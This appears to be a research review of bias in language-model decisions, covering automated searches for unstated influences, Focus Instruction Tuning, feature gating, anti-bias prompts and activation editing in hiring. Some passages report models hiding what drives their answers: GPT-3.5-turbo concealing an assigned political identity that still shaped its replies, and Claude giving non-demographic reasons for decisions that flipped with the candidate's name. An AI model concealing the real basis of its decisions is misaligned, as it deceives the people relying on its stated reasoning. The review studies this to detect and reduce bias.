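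The pattern may not hold for newer models. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five of them, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on job applications, credit files and medical cases that differed only in the person's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. Black names changed the rate of positive hiring decisions by −0.2 points (confidence interval −0.5 to 0.2), which rules out an average effect of 3 points on these materials. However, the study used only 12 basic profiles per task and mostly turned the models' reasoning off, so the difference from earlier results may not be due to the models being newer.

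### Repeat runs and planted biases

To check consistency, Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the loan search on Gemma 3 12B with five random seeds. A gender effect appeared in all five runs, effects of English proficiency and formal tone appeared in four, and an effect of minority ethnicity appeared in two. No effect changed direction between runs. A positive result is therefore fairly dependable, but a single run can easily miss an effect.

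Part of the reason is limited statistical power. With 1,600 pairs, a significance threshold of 0.001 and decisions flipping on a fifth of pairs, the test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 4.6 points. The median effect found was 3.1 points, so the search probably missed other effects of that size. When power is low, the effects that pass the test also tend to be overestimates. Arcuschin and colleagues describe their effect sizes as lower bounds because the strict tests suppress borderline findings, but that reduces the number of findings without making each measured effect smaller.

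The 95% confidence intervals are also confusing, because only 35 of the 52 exclude zero even though all 52 results passed a much stricter test. This is probably because the intervals were calculated with the Agresti–Caffo method, which is designed for two separate groups of applicants. It ignores the pairing, which makes the intervals too wide.

The researchers also planted biases in Gemma 3 27B through its instructions. They tested 20 concepts that the search had proposed for the loan task, each in both directions. In the secret version, they told the model to always approve one kind of applicant, always reject the other, and never mention the reason. In the overt version, they told it to state its preference openly.

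| Planted bias | Cases | Correct result | Cases handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 40 | Report it | 34 (85%) |
| Overt | 40 | Filter it out | 40 (100%) |

The procedure identified the direction correctly in all 34 secret cases it detected. In the other six, the statistical test found the effect, but GPT-5-mini wrongly marked the concept as cited by the model. This kind of error was also more common than the reverse in a separate check on 100 replies, where GPT-5-mini's labels matched the consensus of two human annotators 84% of the time.

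The planted biases were much stronger than the natural ones, so the 85% does not measure how often the procedure would catch a shift of 3 points. The test also used concepts that o3 had already proposed, so it did not cover influences that o3 would overlook.

### Influences that the search leaves out

The procedure can test only concepts that o3 or a person has proposed, and o3 was given only 30 applications per task. People can add their own concepts, which requires a manual list again, but the testing stays automated. A search that edits one application at a time would also miss influences outside the application, such as the order in which candidates are listed. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models ranking four candidates favoured the one listed first by about 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any demographic effect they measured.

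*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a more flexible approach that starts with a model's behaviour in everyday conversations. The behaviour need not be a yes-or-no decision. An AI agent investigates its cause by running 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, the agent edits the prompt, collects new replies and measures how often the behaviour recurs. An investigation costs about $1–2.

The quality check excludes more concepts, including some commonly suspected influences. It rejected résumé length because only 10% of the pairs were acceptable. The longer versions added achievements and the shorter ones removed them. Pairs meant to vary age also changed the amount of work experience, and none passed. Removing these concepts was sensible, but it leaves open whether the models favour long résumés or young applicants. The check is also imperfect, since GPT-5.2's ratings were within one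 point of a human's on only 80% of 75 pairs, and the formal-tone concept passed it.

The results also exclude stated influences by design, and some of these were much larger. In one hiring test, a local address raised the interview rate by 20 points, though the model's reasoning included discussion of where candidates lived. In another, English proficiency raised the rate by 21.5 points, but it was cited in 79% of the model's replies. These influences are easy to find by reading the reasoning, but a stated bias may harm a rejected applicant just as much as an unstated one.

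This affects comparisons between models. The method found no unstated influences in Grok 4.1 Fast's admissions decisions, mainly because the model talked about demographics so often. It discussed race in 67.5% of its replies to the original applications, compared with 6.0% for GPT-4.1, and sometimes listed an applicant's likely minority background as an advantage. In loan decisions, it sometimes mentioned demographics only to call them irrelevant, and the filter could mistake this for citing them as a reason. The lack of findings for Grok therefore does not mean that its decisions were unbiased. In admissions, the first filter removed 62 to 69 of the 79 concepts for every model before anyone measured their effects.

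Finally, people must decide whether an influence is legitimate. Polished English may be relevant to a job that involves writing, but it is hard to justify approving a loan because of it when the applicants' finances are identical. A university that values diversity may want to consider an applicant's background, while another may forbid it. Arcuschin and colleagues leave this judgement to the user and treat each result as a reason to investigate further.

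### Hiding an influence and reducing it

Arcuschin and colleagues did not test any way to reduce the influences they found. In one appendix, they did test instructions, but to conceal an influence rather than reduce it. They told GPT-3.5-turbo to answer a political questionnaire as a moderate or radical Democrat or Republican. Between 18% and 89% of the relevant replies mentioned this identity. When they also told the model to hide the identity, the mentions disappeared, but the role still affected its answers. The Republican role raised its rate of agreement with the statements by 19.4 points without the concealment instruction and by 23.4 points with it.

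A model instructed to ignore a feature might stop mentioning it but still use it. The instruction would then look successful to anyone reading the chain of thought, which is another reason to rerun the counterfactual pairs with the instruction in place.

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) did test a repair, but on language models used as judges, which compare two answers and choose the better one. Its search starts with seven known biases, such as favouring long answers or ones that cite authorities. A "teacher" model rewrites the worse answer to trigger one of these biases. If the judge then chooses that answer, it has to explain its choice at length, and the teacher looks for further biases in the explanation. Any new bias that raises the judge's error rate on a second dataset joins the list, and the cycle repeats up to four times.

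The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small judges, but it accepted any candidate that increased errors at all, a much weaker standard of evidence than McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction. For Qwen3-8B, one accepted bias, "moral licensing", raised the error rate from 36.7% to 37.1%, which is two or three extra mistakes on 620 pairs. The judge's error rate on the unaltered pairs varied by about as much between rounds. Many of the biases also overlap, with separate entries for complexity, elaboration and completeness.

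Length may explain much of the effect. In one check, the rewritten answers raised a Llama judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but the rate fell to 27.9% when Lai and colleagues cut the answers back to about their original length. Most of the increase therefore depended on the added text, but cutting also removes content, so the check does not prove that length was the cause.

To repair the judges, they rewrote the worse answers in a set of training data to include the features favored by the discovered biases, then trained two judges to prefer the better answers anyway. The table gives error rates on RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark that UNMASK examined.

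| Judge | No further training (%) | Ordinary training data (%) | Data with biased rewrites (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 14.3 | 20.6 | 13.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.5 | 23.2 | 20.3 |

Training on the ordinary pairs increased errors, and the biased rewrites were clearly better training data. But they improved both judges by only about one percentage point over no further training, and Mistral's errors on safety questions rose from 13.6% to 20.2%. Lai and colleagues had also used RewardBench to discover the biases, so these results do not show how well the repair would work on unfamiliar data.

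## Training a model to follow instructions about features

Lai and colleagues trained their judges against a list of biases fixed in advance, so handling a bias discovered later would require more training. Focus Instruction Tuning (FIT), which Lamb and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025, is meant to avoid this. It trains a model on prompts that include an instruction to focus on a feature or to ignore one. A user should then be able to name a feature in the prompt and have the model adjust. Lamb and colleagues claim that FIT works with features that people have labelled and features that software has detected, including ones found after the model is in use.

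### Steering by prompt alone

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tried to control which feature a model uses without extra training. Each prompt contained 16 labelled examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. For instance, every text labelled 1 might be a positive film review and every text labelled 0 a negative restaurant review, so the model could be sorting by sentiment or by subject. They then tested the model on 1,200 texts where the two features predicted different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews, and counted how often its answers followed each feature.

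Adding an instruction that described the intended feature helped text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, much more than davinci, a version without that training. For text-davinci-002, the share of answers that followed the intended feature rose by 12.2 percentage points when that feature was the dataset's usual task and by 24.2 points when it was the alternative. For davinci, the changes were +1.6 and −2.4 points. Both models are very old now, but the difference between them suggests that a model has to learn to follow such instructions.

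The effect also depended on the feature. The table shows results for text-davinci-002 on MNLI, where the usual task was to judge whether the premise entails the hypothesis. The first two numeric columns give the share of answers that followed entailment, and the last two give the share that followed the competing feature.

| Competing feature | Entailment, no instruction (%) | Entailment, told to use it (%) | Competing feature, no instruction (%) | Competing feature, told to use it (%) |
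|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre | 65.9 | 86.1 | 34.1 | 75.8 |
| Negation in the hypothesis | 65.3 | 80.1 | 34.7 | 63.4 |
| Relative length | 72.7 | 81.6 | 27.3 | 34.1 |
| Word overlap | 60.8 | 70.9 | 39.2 | 35.4 |

The model switched easily to using genre, but not to using length or word overlap. When told to use word overlap, it did so slightly less often than before. Si and colleagues suggest that such features are harder for models to recognise. Results were similar for reviews. Telling the model to sort them by source (film site or restaurant site) raised the share of answers that did so from 7.6% to 98.9%, but telling it to sort them by whether they contained words in capitals raised the corresponding share only from 1.6% to 38.3%.

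None of the instructions in these experiments named a feature to ignore. The closest was telling the model to judge entailment, and its answers still matched the word-overlap rule in 29.1% of the cases where the two features conflicted. Some of these answers were probably ordinary mistakes, because there were only two labels and every wrong answer counted as following word overlap. Si and colleagues chose all the features by hand and suggested automatic discovery as an extension.

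### A target that depends on the instruction

FIT turns this kind of steering into a training task. Let x be an input, y its correct answer, and y_s the answer associated with the value of the spurious feature in x. The prompt contains a task instruction I and sometimes a feature instruction F. Lamb and colleagues define a "focus label", which is the answer the model should give under that instruction:

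- y_focus = y if F is absent, or tells the model to focus on the core feature, to ignore the spurious feature, or both
- y_focus = y_s if F tells the model to focus on the spurious feature

Training then minimises the usual loss for fine-tuning, with the focus label as the target:

L(θ) = E[ −log p_θ(y_focus | I, F, x) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, p_θ is the probability the model gives to the target, and E is the average over training examples and feature instructions. The only difference from ordinary fine-tuning is that the target for a given text can change with the instruction.

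One of Lamb and colleagues' examples comes from BBQ, a set of questions about social bias. A woman and a man are interviewing an engineering candidate. Suppose the text says that the woman asked the technical question, and the model must say who asked it.

| Feature instruction | Target |
|---|---|
| None | The woman |
| Ignore gender | The woman |
| Focus on gender | The man |

"The man" is the wrong answer, but a gender stereotype would suggest it. Nobody would want this answer in practice, but using it as a training target makes the target depend on the instruction. If the training data contained only "ignore gender" examples, the target would always be the correct answer, and the model could succeed without reading the instruction. Examples in which the man asked the question don't provide this contrast, because their target is "the man" whatever the instruction.

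### Making the spurious feature uninformative

The contrast disappears if the spurious feature nearly always agrees with the correct answer. Lamb and colleagues therefore make the spurious feature independent of the correct answer in the training data. In their MNLI experiment, they associated each genre of text with a label. If fiction goes with contradiction, for example, then y_s is "contradiction" for every fiction pair. They selected the training pairs so that genre had a predictivity of 1/3, which is the chance level for three equally common labels. The correct answer and the genre's label therefore differ in two thirds of the training pairs.

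Suppose that half of the instructions call for y and half for y_s, and that a model ignores them and always answers y. If genre had a predictivity of 0.9, the model would match its target 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 95% of the time, so following the instructions would improve its accuracy very little. With a predictivity of 1/3, it would match only 67% of the time.

Independence between genre and the correct answer also makes the instruction to ignore genre meaningful, because using genre then brings no benefit. If genre helped to predict the answer, a model told to ignore it could still reduce its loss by using genre whenever it couldn't work out the answer from the sentences' meaning, and training would reinforce the use of genre despite the instruction.

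An instruction to ignore a cue can work very badly when the model's training data strongly linked that cue to the answer. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) reports a November 2026 experiment on Qwen3 and Gemma models fine-tuned on prompts with an annotation that always indicated the correct answer. The models were then tested on 300 questions where the annotation indicated a wrong answer and the prompt included an instruction to ignore it. The instruction barely helped Qwen3, which got 9 questions right with it and 4 without it. Gemma got none right with the instruction. Under the same instruction, versions of Qwen3 and Gemma fine-tuned without the annotation got 234 and 259 right, respectively.

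When only about 5% of the training examples carried the annotation, the rate at which a model followed the misleading cue rose from 59.7% to 86.0%, though this comes from a single training run. Adding "ignore the annotation" to every training prompt would not by itself remove the incentive to use it, because a model that used the annotation would still get every answer right. The experiment does not test FIT, since these models had no FIT training, but it does show that FIT's balanced data may matter as much as its instructions.

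### Steering by genre

Lamb and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B as their main models. They measured "focus accuracy", the share of answers that match the focus label. Under the instruction "focus on genre", high focus accuracy means that the model usually gives the answer associated with the genre, even when that answer is wrong.

They tested the models on sets where genre's predictivity was 0.9 and sets where it was 0.1. The scores that three imaginary models would get if they never made mistakes about meaning or genre show why both kinds of set were used.

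| Imaginary model | "Ignore genre", 0.9 | "Ignore genre", 0.1 | "Focus on genre", 0.9 | "Focus on genre", 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses meaning | 100% | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| Always uses genre | 90% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Follows the instruction | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All three models score well at a predictivity of 0.9. At 0.1, their scores differ clearly, but only if the test includes both instructions, because a model that never uses genre gets a perfect score when told to ignore it, whether or not it is following the instruction.

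Lamb and colleagues held some genres out of training and found that focus accuracy on these was above 80% when they told the models to use the core feature or to ignore genre. This result mainly shows that the models' ability to judge entailment carried over to new kinds of text. It is weak evidence that the models can ignore new features, because they had never seen the new genres paired with particular labels and so had no association to suppress. A model that disregarded the instruction and just compared the two sentences would have done just as well.

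The opposite instruction, "focus on genre", can't answer this question either. The model would have to know which label the researchers had associated with an unfamiliar genre, and neither the prompt nor the training data contains this information.

### Steering by social bias

BBQ is a better test of unfamiliar features because models learn stereotypes from their original training data. For example, a model can be biased about religion even if FIT never covered it, and may know which answer the stereotype suggests. Lamb and colleagues trained on six of BBQ's bias features and report that the steering carried over to the other three, which they held out.

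But the held-out features were still social biases, and the questions had the same format. A model could learn from the six training categories to answer only from what the text states, and do the same for the other three regardless of which feature the instruction names. This again makes "focus on" the more informative instruction, because to follow it for a new category, the model has to connect the feature's name with a stereotype it has already learned.

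Neither experiment resembles a case where a company discovers a very different kind of shortcut, such as a preference for long answers. Si and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about such cases. On MNLI, their instructions worked least well for length and word overlap, both of which UNMASK found among BERT's shortcuts.

### What ordinary fine-tuning already does

Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers, the most informative baseline, did as well as FIT or better in most of the comparisons under "ignore" instructions. FIT's clear advantage was under "focus on the spurious feature", where the correct response was the spurious answer, which ordinary fine-tuning had not taught the model to give.

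This is less surprising than it may seem, because the researchers made genre independent of the label in the training data. With genre no longer useful for predicting the label, ordinary fine-tuning already works against the shortcut, much like retraining a classifier on balanced groups. FIT uses the same data, but its "focus on genre" examples also teach the model which label goes with each genre. The model then has to suppress an association that an ordinarily fine-tuned model never learned.

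FIT is probably not worth the trouble for someone who has one task, knows the spurious features in advance, and always wants the model to ignore them. It makes more sense when the same model has to treat a feature differently for different users, such as universities with opposite rules about applicants' backgrounds.

That flexibility is risky because a model trained to give stereotyped answers on request can also give them to someone who asks in bad faith. Chung, Han and colleagues (2026), who developed a related method for images and sound in *FiLoRA*, acknowledge that people could use such control to amplify harmful biases.

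*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a different way to use an instruction about a spurious feature. The researchers trained a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance had higher scores. They left this correlation in place and added an instruction telling the model to give such reviews a higher score. On test reviews where the correlation was reversed, the model was much more accurate than one trained on the same data without the instruction. The best version of the instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation.

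A plausible explanation is that the instruction accounts for the correlation, so the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit. Both methods instruct the model to use the cue during training, but inoculation keeps the original labels, while FIT replaces them with the answer the cue points to. Inoculation also doesn't need balanced data. But it requires someone to name the cue before training, so it can't handle a cue discovered later.

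### Reworded instructions, general ability and overlapping features

A model might learn to react to a fixed phrase instead of understanding it. Lamb and colleagues therefore tested paraphrased versions of the instructions, and the steering still worked, so the models probably hadn't only memorised the exact wording. Because the paraphrases referred to the same features, the test doesn't show that the models would understand instructions about an unfamiliar kind of feature.

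The FIT models largely kept their general abilities when tested on Alpaca-GPT, a collection of everyday instructions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. This matters because narrow fine-tuning can make a model worse at other tasks.

FIT worked less well on HANS, whose three word-overlap rules are nested. Every example that fits the narrowest rule also fits the other two, so an instruction to focus on one rule and ignore another has no clear meaning. Genre and entailment are much easier to separate, because one can change the genre of a pair of sentences without changing the logical relation between them.

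Many real features overlap in this way. Others, like word overlap itself, are necessary for the task, so an instruction to ignore them could lead to wrong answers. The focus label is defined as if following an ignore instruction always led to the correct answer, so the definition does not cover this case.

### Controlling the use of features inside the model

Focus accuracy measures only the model's answers. Chung and colleagues object that a model can give the requested answer without changing what it relies on internally. Their method, FiLoRA, gives the instruction more direct control over the model's computation.

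FiLoRA starts from LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's weight matrix W alone and trains a small matrix to add to it. FiLoRA trains several of these additions, one for each group of features, such as the plot of a film or the visual style of its poster. A small network reads the instruction and sets a "gate" between 0 and 1 for each group:

W′ = W + Σ g_k(F) ΔW_k

Here F is the instruction, ΔW_k is the addition for group k, and g_k(F) is its gate. An instruction to ignore visual style should push the gate for the visual style group towards 0.

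As in FIT, the training target is sometimes the answer that a spurious feature would suggest. Chung and colleagues got these answers by asking a frozen model to respond using only the spurious cues, for example to guess a film's genre from the colours and lettering of its poster. The answers matched the true labels 59% to 68% of the time, depending on the dataset. They are approximate because the model might also have used other information, but the step shows that software can do part of the labelling.

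To measure reliance, they calculated how strongly the probability of the answer responds to a small change in each gate.

| Instruction | Sensitivity to core gates | Sensitivity to spurious gates |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on core features | 0.184 | 0.071 |
| Neutral | 0.112 | 0.098 |
| Ignore core features | 0.069 | 0.153 |

The balance shifts in the intended direction. But sensitivity to a gate doesn't measure reliance on an input feature, because the poster's colours could also affect the answer through other groups or the frozen model. Chung and colleagues therefore also removed spurious features from the inputs, and found that FiLoRA's predictions changed less than those of a model with only a prompt or ordinary fine-tuning.

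*GUIDE* (Han, Chung and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, uses edited inputs in its main measure. The researchers masked or corrupted one kind of evidence, such as the background of a picture, and measured how much the probability of the answer changed. An instruction to suppress the background reduced this change without making the model much less sensitive overall. This test is close to one with counterfactual pairs, and it provides better evidence than the gates alone. GUIDE's gates can also change while the model writes its answer, whereas FiLoRA sets them once per instruction.

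These methods may be less flexible than FIT for features discovered after deployment. The groups are fixed during training, so a new instruction can only turn existing groups up or down. If the spurious feature is a watermark on the poster and no group covers watermarks, the closest option may be to suppress visual appearance as a whole. The choice of groups also matters. When Chung and colleagues assigned the groups at random, the ratio of core to spurious sensitivity fell from 2.47 to 1.08. They otherwise chose the groups from a human-defined list of feature types, and suggest that future work learn the groups automatically.

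### Using features that a detector has found

Lamb and colleagues' claim about manual and automatic detection covers two situations that require different information about a feature. To include a feature in FIT's training data, someone needs its value in each example to balance the data, and the label associated with each value to set the "focus on" targets. To write a new ignore instruction for a trained model, someone needs only the feature's name.

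Some detectors could supply at least part of what training requires. UNMASK's code computes a feature's value for every example, and its statistical tests identify the associated label. In MNLI, a negation word in the hypothesis is associated with contradiction, but the absence of one isn't associated with any single label, so "focus on negation words" has no obvious target when the hypothesis contains none. The procedure of Arcuschin and colleagues can detect that a model favours loan applicants with good English, but the applications don't come with correct decisions, which FIT needs as targets for "ignore".

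At inference time, the claim is almost trivially true, because anyone can type the name of a detected feature into a prompt. That only helps if the model then relies on the feature less. Lamb and colleagues did not test this with a detector's output, since people had defined both the genres and the BBQ categories. FiLoRA and GUIDE don't test it either, because their feature groups also come from lists that people wrote.

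Automatically detected features would probably be harder to use in instructions than genres or social categories, which have short, familiar names. The word-ranking method of Wang and colleagues (2022) produces a list of words such as "Spielberg", which someone has to turn into an instruction. "Ignore the word Spielberg" may be too narrow, and "ignore names" may be too broad. The description of an autoencoder's unit can also be wrong.

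*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) includes a prompt that instructs the model to describe possible spurious features in an image and then answer a question about the image without using them. This combines detection and an ignore instruction in one step, but the prompt includes no check that the listed features are the ones that influence the model. The model could list an irrelevant background object and still rely on a spurious feature it didn't list.

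*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) detects spurious words more carefully. It ranks words by how much they influence the model's output and asks the model to judge which of them are spurious. It then suppresses the most influential spurious word and has the model answer again. This raised accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average. Suppressing another of these spurious words, chosen at random, raised it by 1.5 points, and suppressing the least influential one raised it by 0.7. The ranking therefore accounts for much of the improvement. But the method suppresses the word directly, so the result doesn't show that telling the model to ignore the word would work as well.

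A proper test of Lamb and colleagues' claim needs a model that relies on a shortcut FIT has not covered. Researchers could train a model with FIT on genre and social biases, and leave a different cue, such as the annotation that Qwen3 and Gemma failed to handle, correlated with the correct answers. A detector would then have to find and describe the cue without help. The researchers would put that description into an ignore instruction and measure the flip rate on counterfactual pairs with and without the instruction. They would also need to run the test on an ordinary fine-tuned model, to see whether FIT on other features makes the new instruction more effective.

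## Anti-bias instructions in realistic hiring prompts

Methods such as FIT need access to a model's weights, but a company that rents a commercial model usually controls only the prompt. It can still add an instruction to disregard race and gender. Nobody has to discover these features, because people have long suspected them and broadly agree that they should not decide who gets a job interview.

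### Short scenarios

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested anti-bias instructions on Claude 2.0. They wrote paragraph-long descriptions of people awaiting 70 kinds of decision, such as a loan, a visa or a job offer. "Yes" was always the good outcome for the person. Varying the person's age, race and gender gave 9,450 questions. For each group they calculated a discrimination score, the average difference in the log odds of "yes" between that group and 60-year-old white men. If the white men had a 50% chance of "yes", a group with a score of 1 would have a 73% chance.

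Without any anti-bias instruction, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race and gender were smaller when only a name signalled them.

Tamkin and colleagues then appended various statements to the questions. Two of the most effective were a statement that the law forbids considering protected characteristics and an instruction to decide as if the model had seen a redacted profile. Each reduced the average score to about 0.15, roughly the difference between a 50% and a 54% chance of "yes". The new decisions correlated with the original ones at about 0.92, so the model was not simply giving everyone the same answer. But the original decisions were biased, and *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such instructions can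 move answers further from those of a model that never saw the attributes.

Rewriting the questions in another style, such as a more emotional one, changed the score about as much as switching between instructions did. Tamkin and colleagues warned that longer documents, such as résumés, might give different results.

### Adding a company and a quota

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this with up to 120 real résumés of IT workers. They changed the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions:

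1. a short reminder that discrimination is illegal
2. a stronger warning from Tamkin and colleagues against favouring or disfavouring any group
3. advice to check for hidden assumptions and for requirements that might exclude protected groups
4. a long statement about fairness, which warns that favouring a group with good intentions is still bias

With little else in the prompt, the models treated Black and white candidates almost equally. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose to interview Black candidates than white candidates, averaged over the four instructions.

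| Model | Short prompt | With Meta's details |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 |

Part of the increase comes from the models becoming stricter. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates with the short prompt but 40% with Meta's details. When nearly everyone gets an interview, few candidates are borderline, so a mild preference changes few decisions. The odds ratio largely corrects for this, and for Mistral it still rose from about 1.2 to 1.6 in favour of Black candidates. So the added details seem to have strengthened the preference as well as letting it affect more decisions.

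No instruction was best for every model. With Mistral, the second instruction left a gap of 4 points, while the others left 13 to 15. With Gemini, the second left 11 points, nearly the largest gap of the four instructions. With GPT-4o, the short legal reminder left 1 point and the others left 7 to 10. A company therefore can't choose a wording based on another model's results. The third instruction is a poor test of telling a model to ignore race, since it is mainly a warning about excluding protected groups.

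Karvonen and Marks published no results without an anti-bias instruction, so their experiment shows that large gaps can remain despite these instructions, but not whether the instructions reduced the gaps.

In another test, the commercial models had to write a brief reason before answering. With Meta's details, the race gap was 0.2 points for Gemini, 2.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.8 for GPT-4o. The gaps grew to 7.2, 7.7 and 4.6 points when the prompt added that the company could interview only 10 of more than 200 applicants and wanted roughly the top 10%. With this addition, Gemini and GPT-4o also favoured women by nearly 8 points.

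Whenever the added context produced a clear bias, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, the same directions that Arcuschin and colleagues' automated search later found. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused the bias, but the bias was about as large after they deleted it. It also appeared with details from Palantir and a job in Texas. These prompts were not fully realistic, because they described the company at length but barely described the job. Irrelevant preferences may affect a model's decisions more when the prompt gives few job requirements.

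### Colleges and stated reasons

Karvonen and Marks also found a gap after removing candidates' names. They added one line saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni technology network of Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, or of Georgetown or Emory, which have mostly white students. Despite the anti-bias instructions, Gemma-3 12B and Mistral chose candidates from the Black colleges 7.6 percentage points more often on average. The colleges may also differ in prestige and other ways, so this gap alone does not prove that the models were responding to race.

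The models' stated reasons did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched them for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found none that cited race or gender. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning at length, changed its decision when the name changed, and none of the reasoning mentioned demographics. In one case, Claude accepted "Tamika Williams", citing her transferable government experience, and rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly on the grounds that his experience was mostly in government and the military.

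### Moving activations to a midpoint

Karvonen and Marks's alternative changes the model's activations while it reads the prompt. They ran each model on Tamkin and colleagues' short scenarios and, in every layer, averaged the activations over all tokens, separately for the two groups. Call the averages r₁ for white people and r₂ for Black people. The scaled difference between them is

d = (r₁ − r₂) / (σ + ε)

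where σ is the standard deviation of each number in the activations and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The scaling stops a few highly variable numbers from dominating. Dividing d by its own length gives a direction u of length 1. The position of any activation v along this direction is the product v·u, and the midpoint between the two groups is

b = ½ (r₁·u + r₂·u)

The edit then moves every activation to the midpoint:

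v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

Suppose the white versions have an average position of 10 along the race direction and the Black versions have an average of 8. The correction moves an activation at 10.5 or 7 to the midpoint, 9, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Karvonen and Marks calculated a second direction for gender and applied both corrections at every token in every layer.

This technique, called affine concept editing, comes from *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), a paper on controlling when models refuse requests. "Affine" means that the edit uses a reference point other than zero. In the example, moving everything to zero would put both groups far outside the model's normal range. When Karvonen and Marks tried moving values to zero in the Gemma-3 models, the models often could not give a valid answer.

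The next table compares the four open models before and after the edit, with Meta's details in the prompt. MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that Lamb and colleagues also used, measures any loss of general ability.

| Model | Race gap before → after (points) | Interview rate before → after (%) | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 39.7 → 32.9 | −0.1 |
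| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 53.5 → 67.0 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 83.1 → 86.7 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 79.6 → 79.3 | −0.5 |

Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining bias across all their tests was typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. These figures are averages over the four instructions, and some individual results were higher. For example, with the third instruction, the edited Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points.

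The edit also reduced the gaps between colleges, although the directions came from short scenarios that never mentioned these colleges. That is the best evidence that the models had inferred race from the college. In Gemma-3 12B, the edit overshot slightly and left a gap of 2.1 points in favour of the mostly white colleges.

The edit also changes interview rates, which is a less obvious drawback. Karvonen and Marks attribute the change mainly to the correction of bias, but that doesn't explain the results for Gemma-3 12B. Before the edit, that model accepted 48% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates. Closing the gap alone should have produced a rate between those two, but the edited model accepted 67% of both groups. The edit made the model more lenient overall, which matters to a company with a fixed number of interviews. In the short prompts, where there was little bias to correct,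 interview rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

### Tests on newer models

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) compares models' scores with and without an anti-bias instruction. The researchers converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format and had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, score each one from 1 to 10 under 12 male and 12 female names. Without an instruction, résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average than those with male names. With an instruction to disregard the name and gender completely, the gap was 0.14 points. The confidence interval for the instruction's effect on the gap runs from a reduction of 0.07 points to an increase of 0.02, so the instruction may have had no effect and probably removed less than half of the gap. The study tested only one wording of the instruction.

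Replacing the name with a placeholder removed nearly all of the gap, because it made the male and female versions identical. However, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder. Redaction also leaves other clues in place. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) reports that 18 models could infer gender from hobbies and ethnicity from languages in anonymised résumés. In that study, which used Singapore's ethnic groups, Chinese and Caucasian men did better than Malay and Indian women.

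The direction of bias is less uniform than Karvonen and Marks's results suggest. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) found that six small models gave women lower scores when job advertisements used words like "competitive" and "decisive". Phrases like "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-white candidates. Results also depend on the measure used. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five older models estimated salaries for matched résumés, and their estimates were 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. Part of that gap came from gendered descriptions that the researchers had added, such as "understanding" for women and "technical" for men.

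Some newer models show little bias in simpler tests. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of profiles with Black and white names, without an anti-bias instruction. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names by at most 3.0 points. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap for race or gender. The prompts named a real company and location but left out the culture text and the quota. So a company's name alone may not be enough to produce gaps of 10 points, though the profiles and most of the models also differed from those of Karvonen and Marks.

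*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) includes even newer models. Changing the demographic details on a CV altered GPT-6 Luna's shortlists about as much as running the model again on the same CVs, and altered GPT-6.1 Sol's even less. These results and Vohra and Ravikiran's finding of no significant effects suggest that the problem has become smaller. But the models Karvonen and Marks tested also looked fair until the prompt became more detailed, so a company would need to test a new model with its own hiring prompt.

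### Choosing between an instruction and an edit

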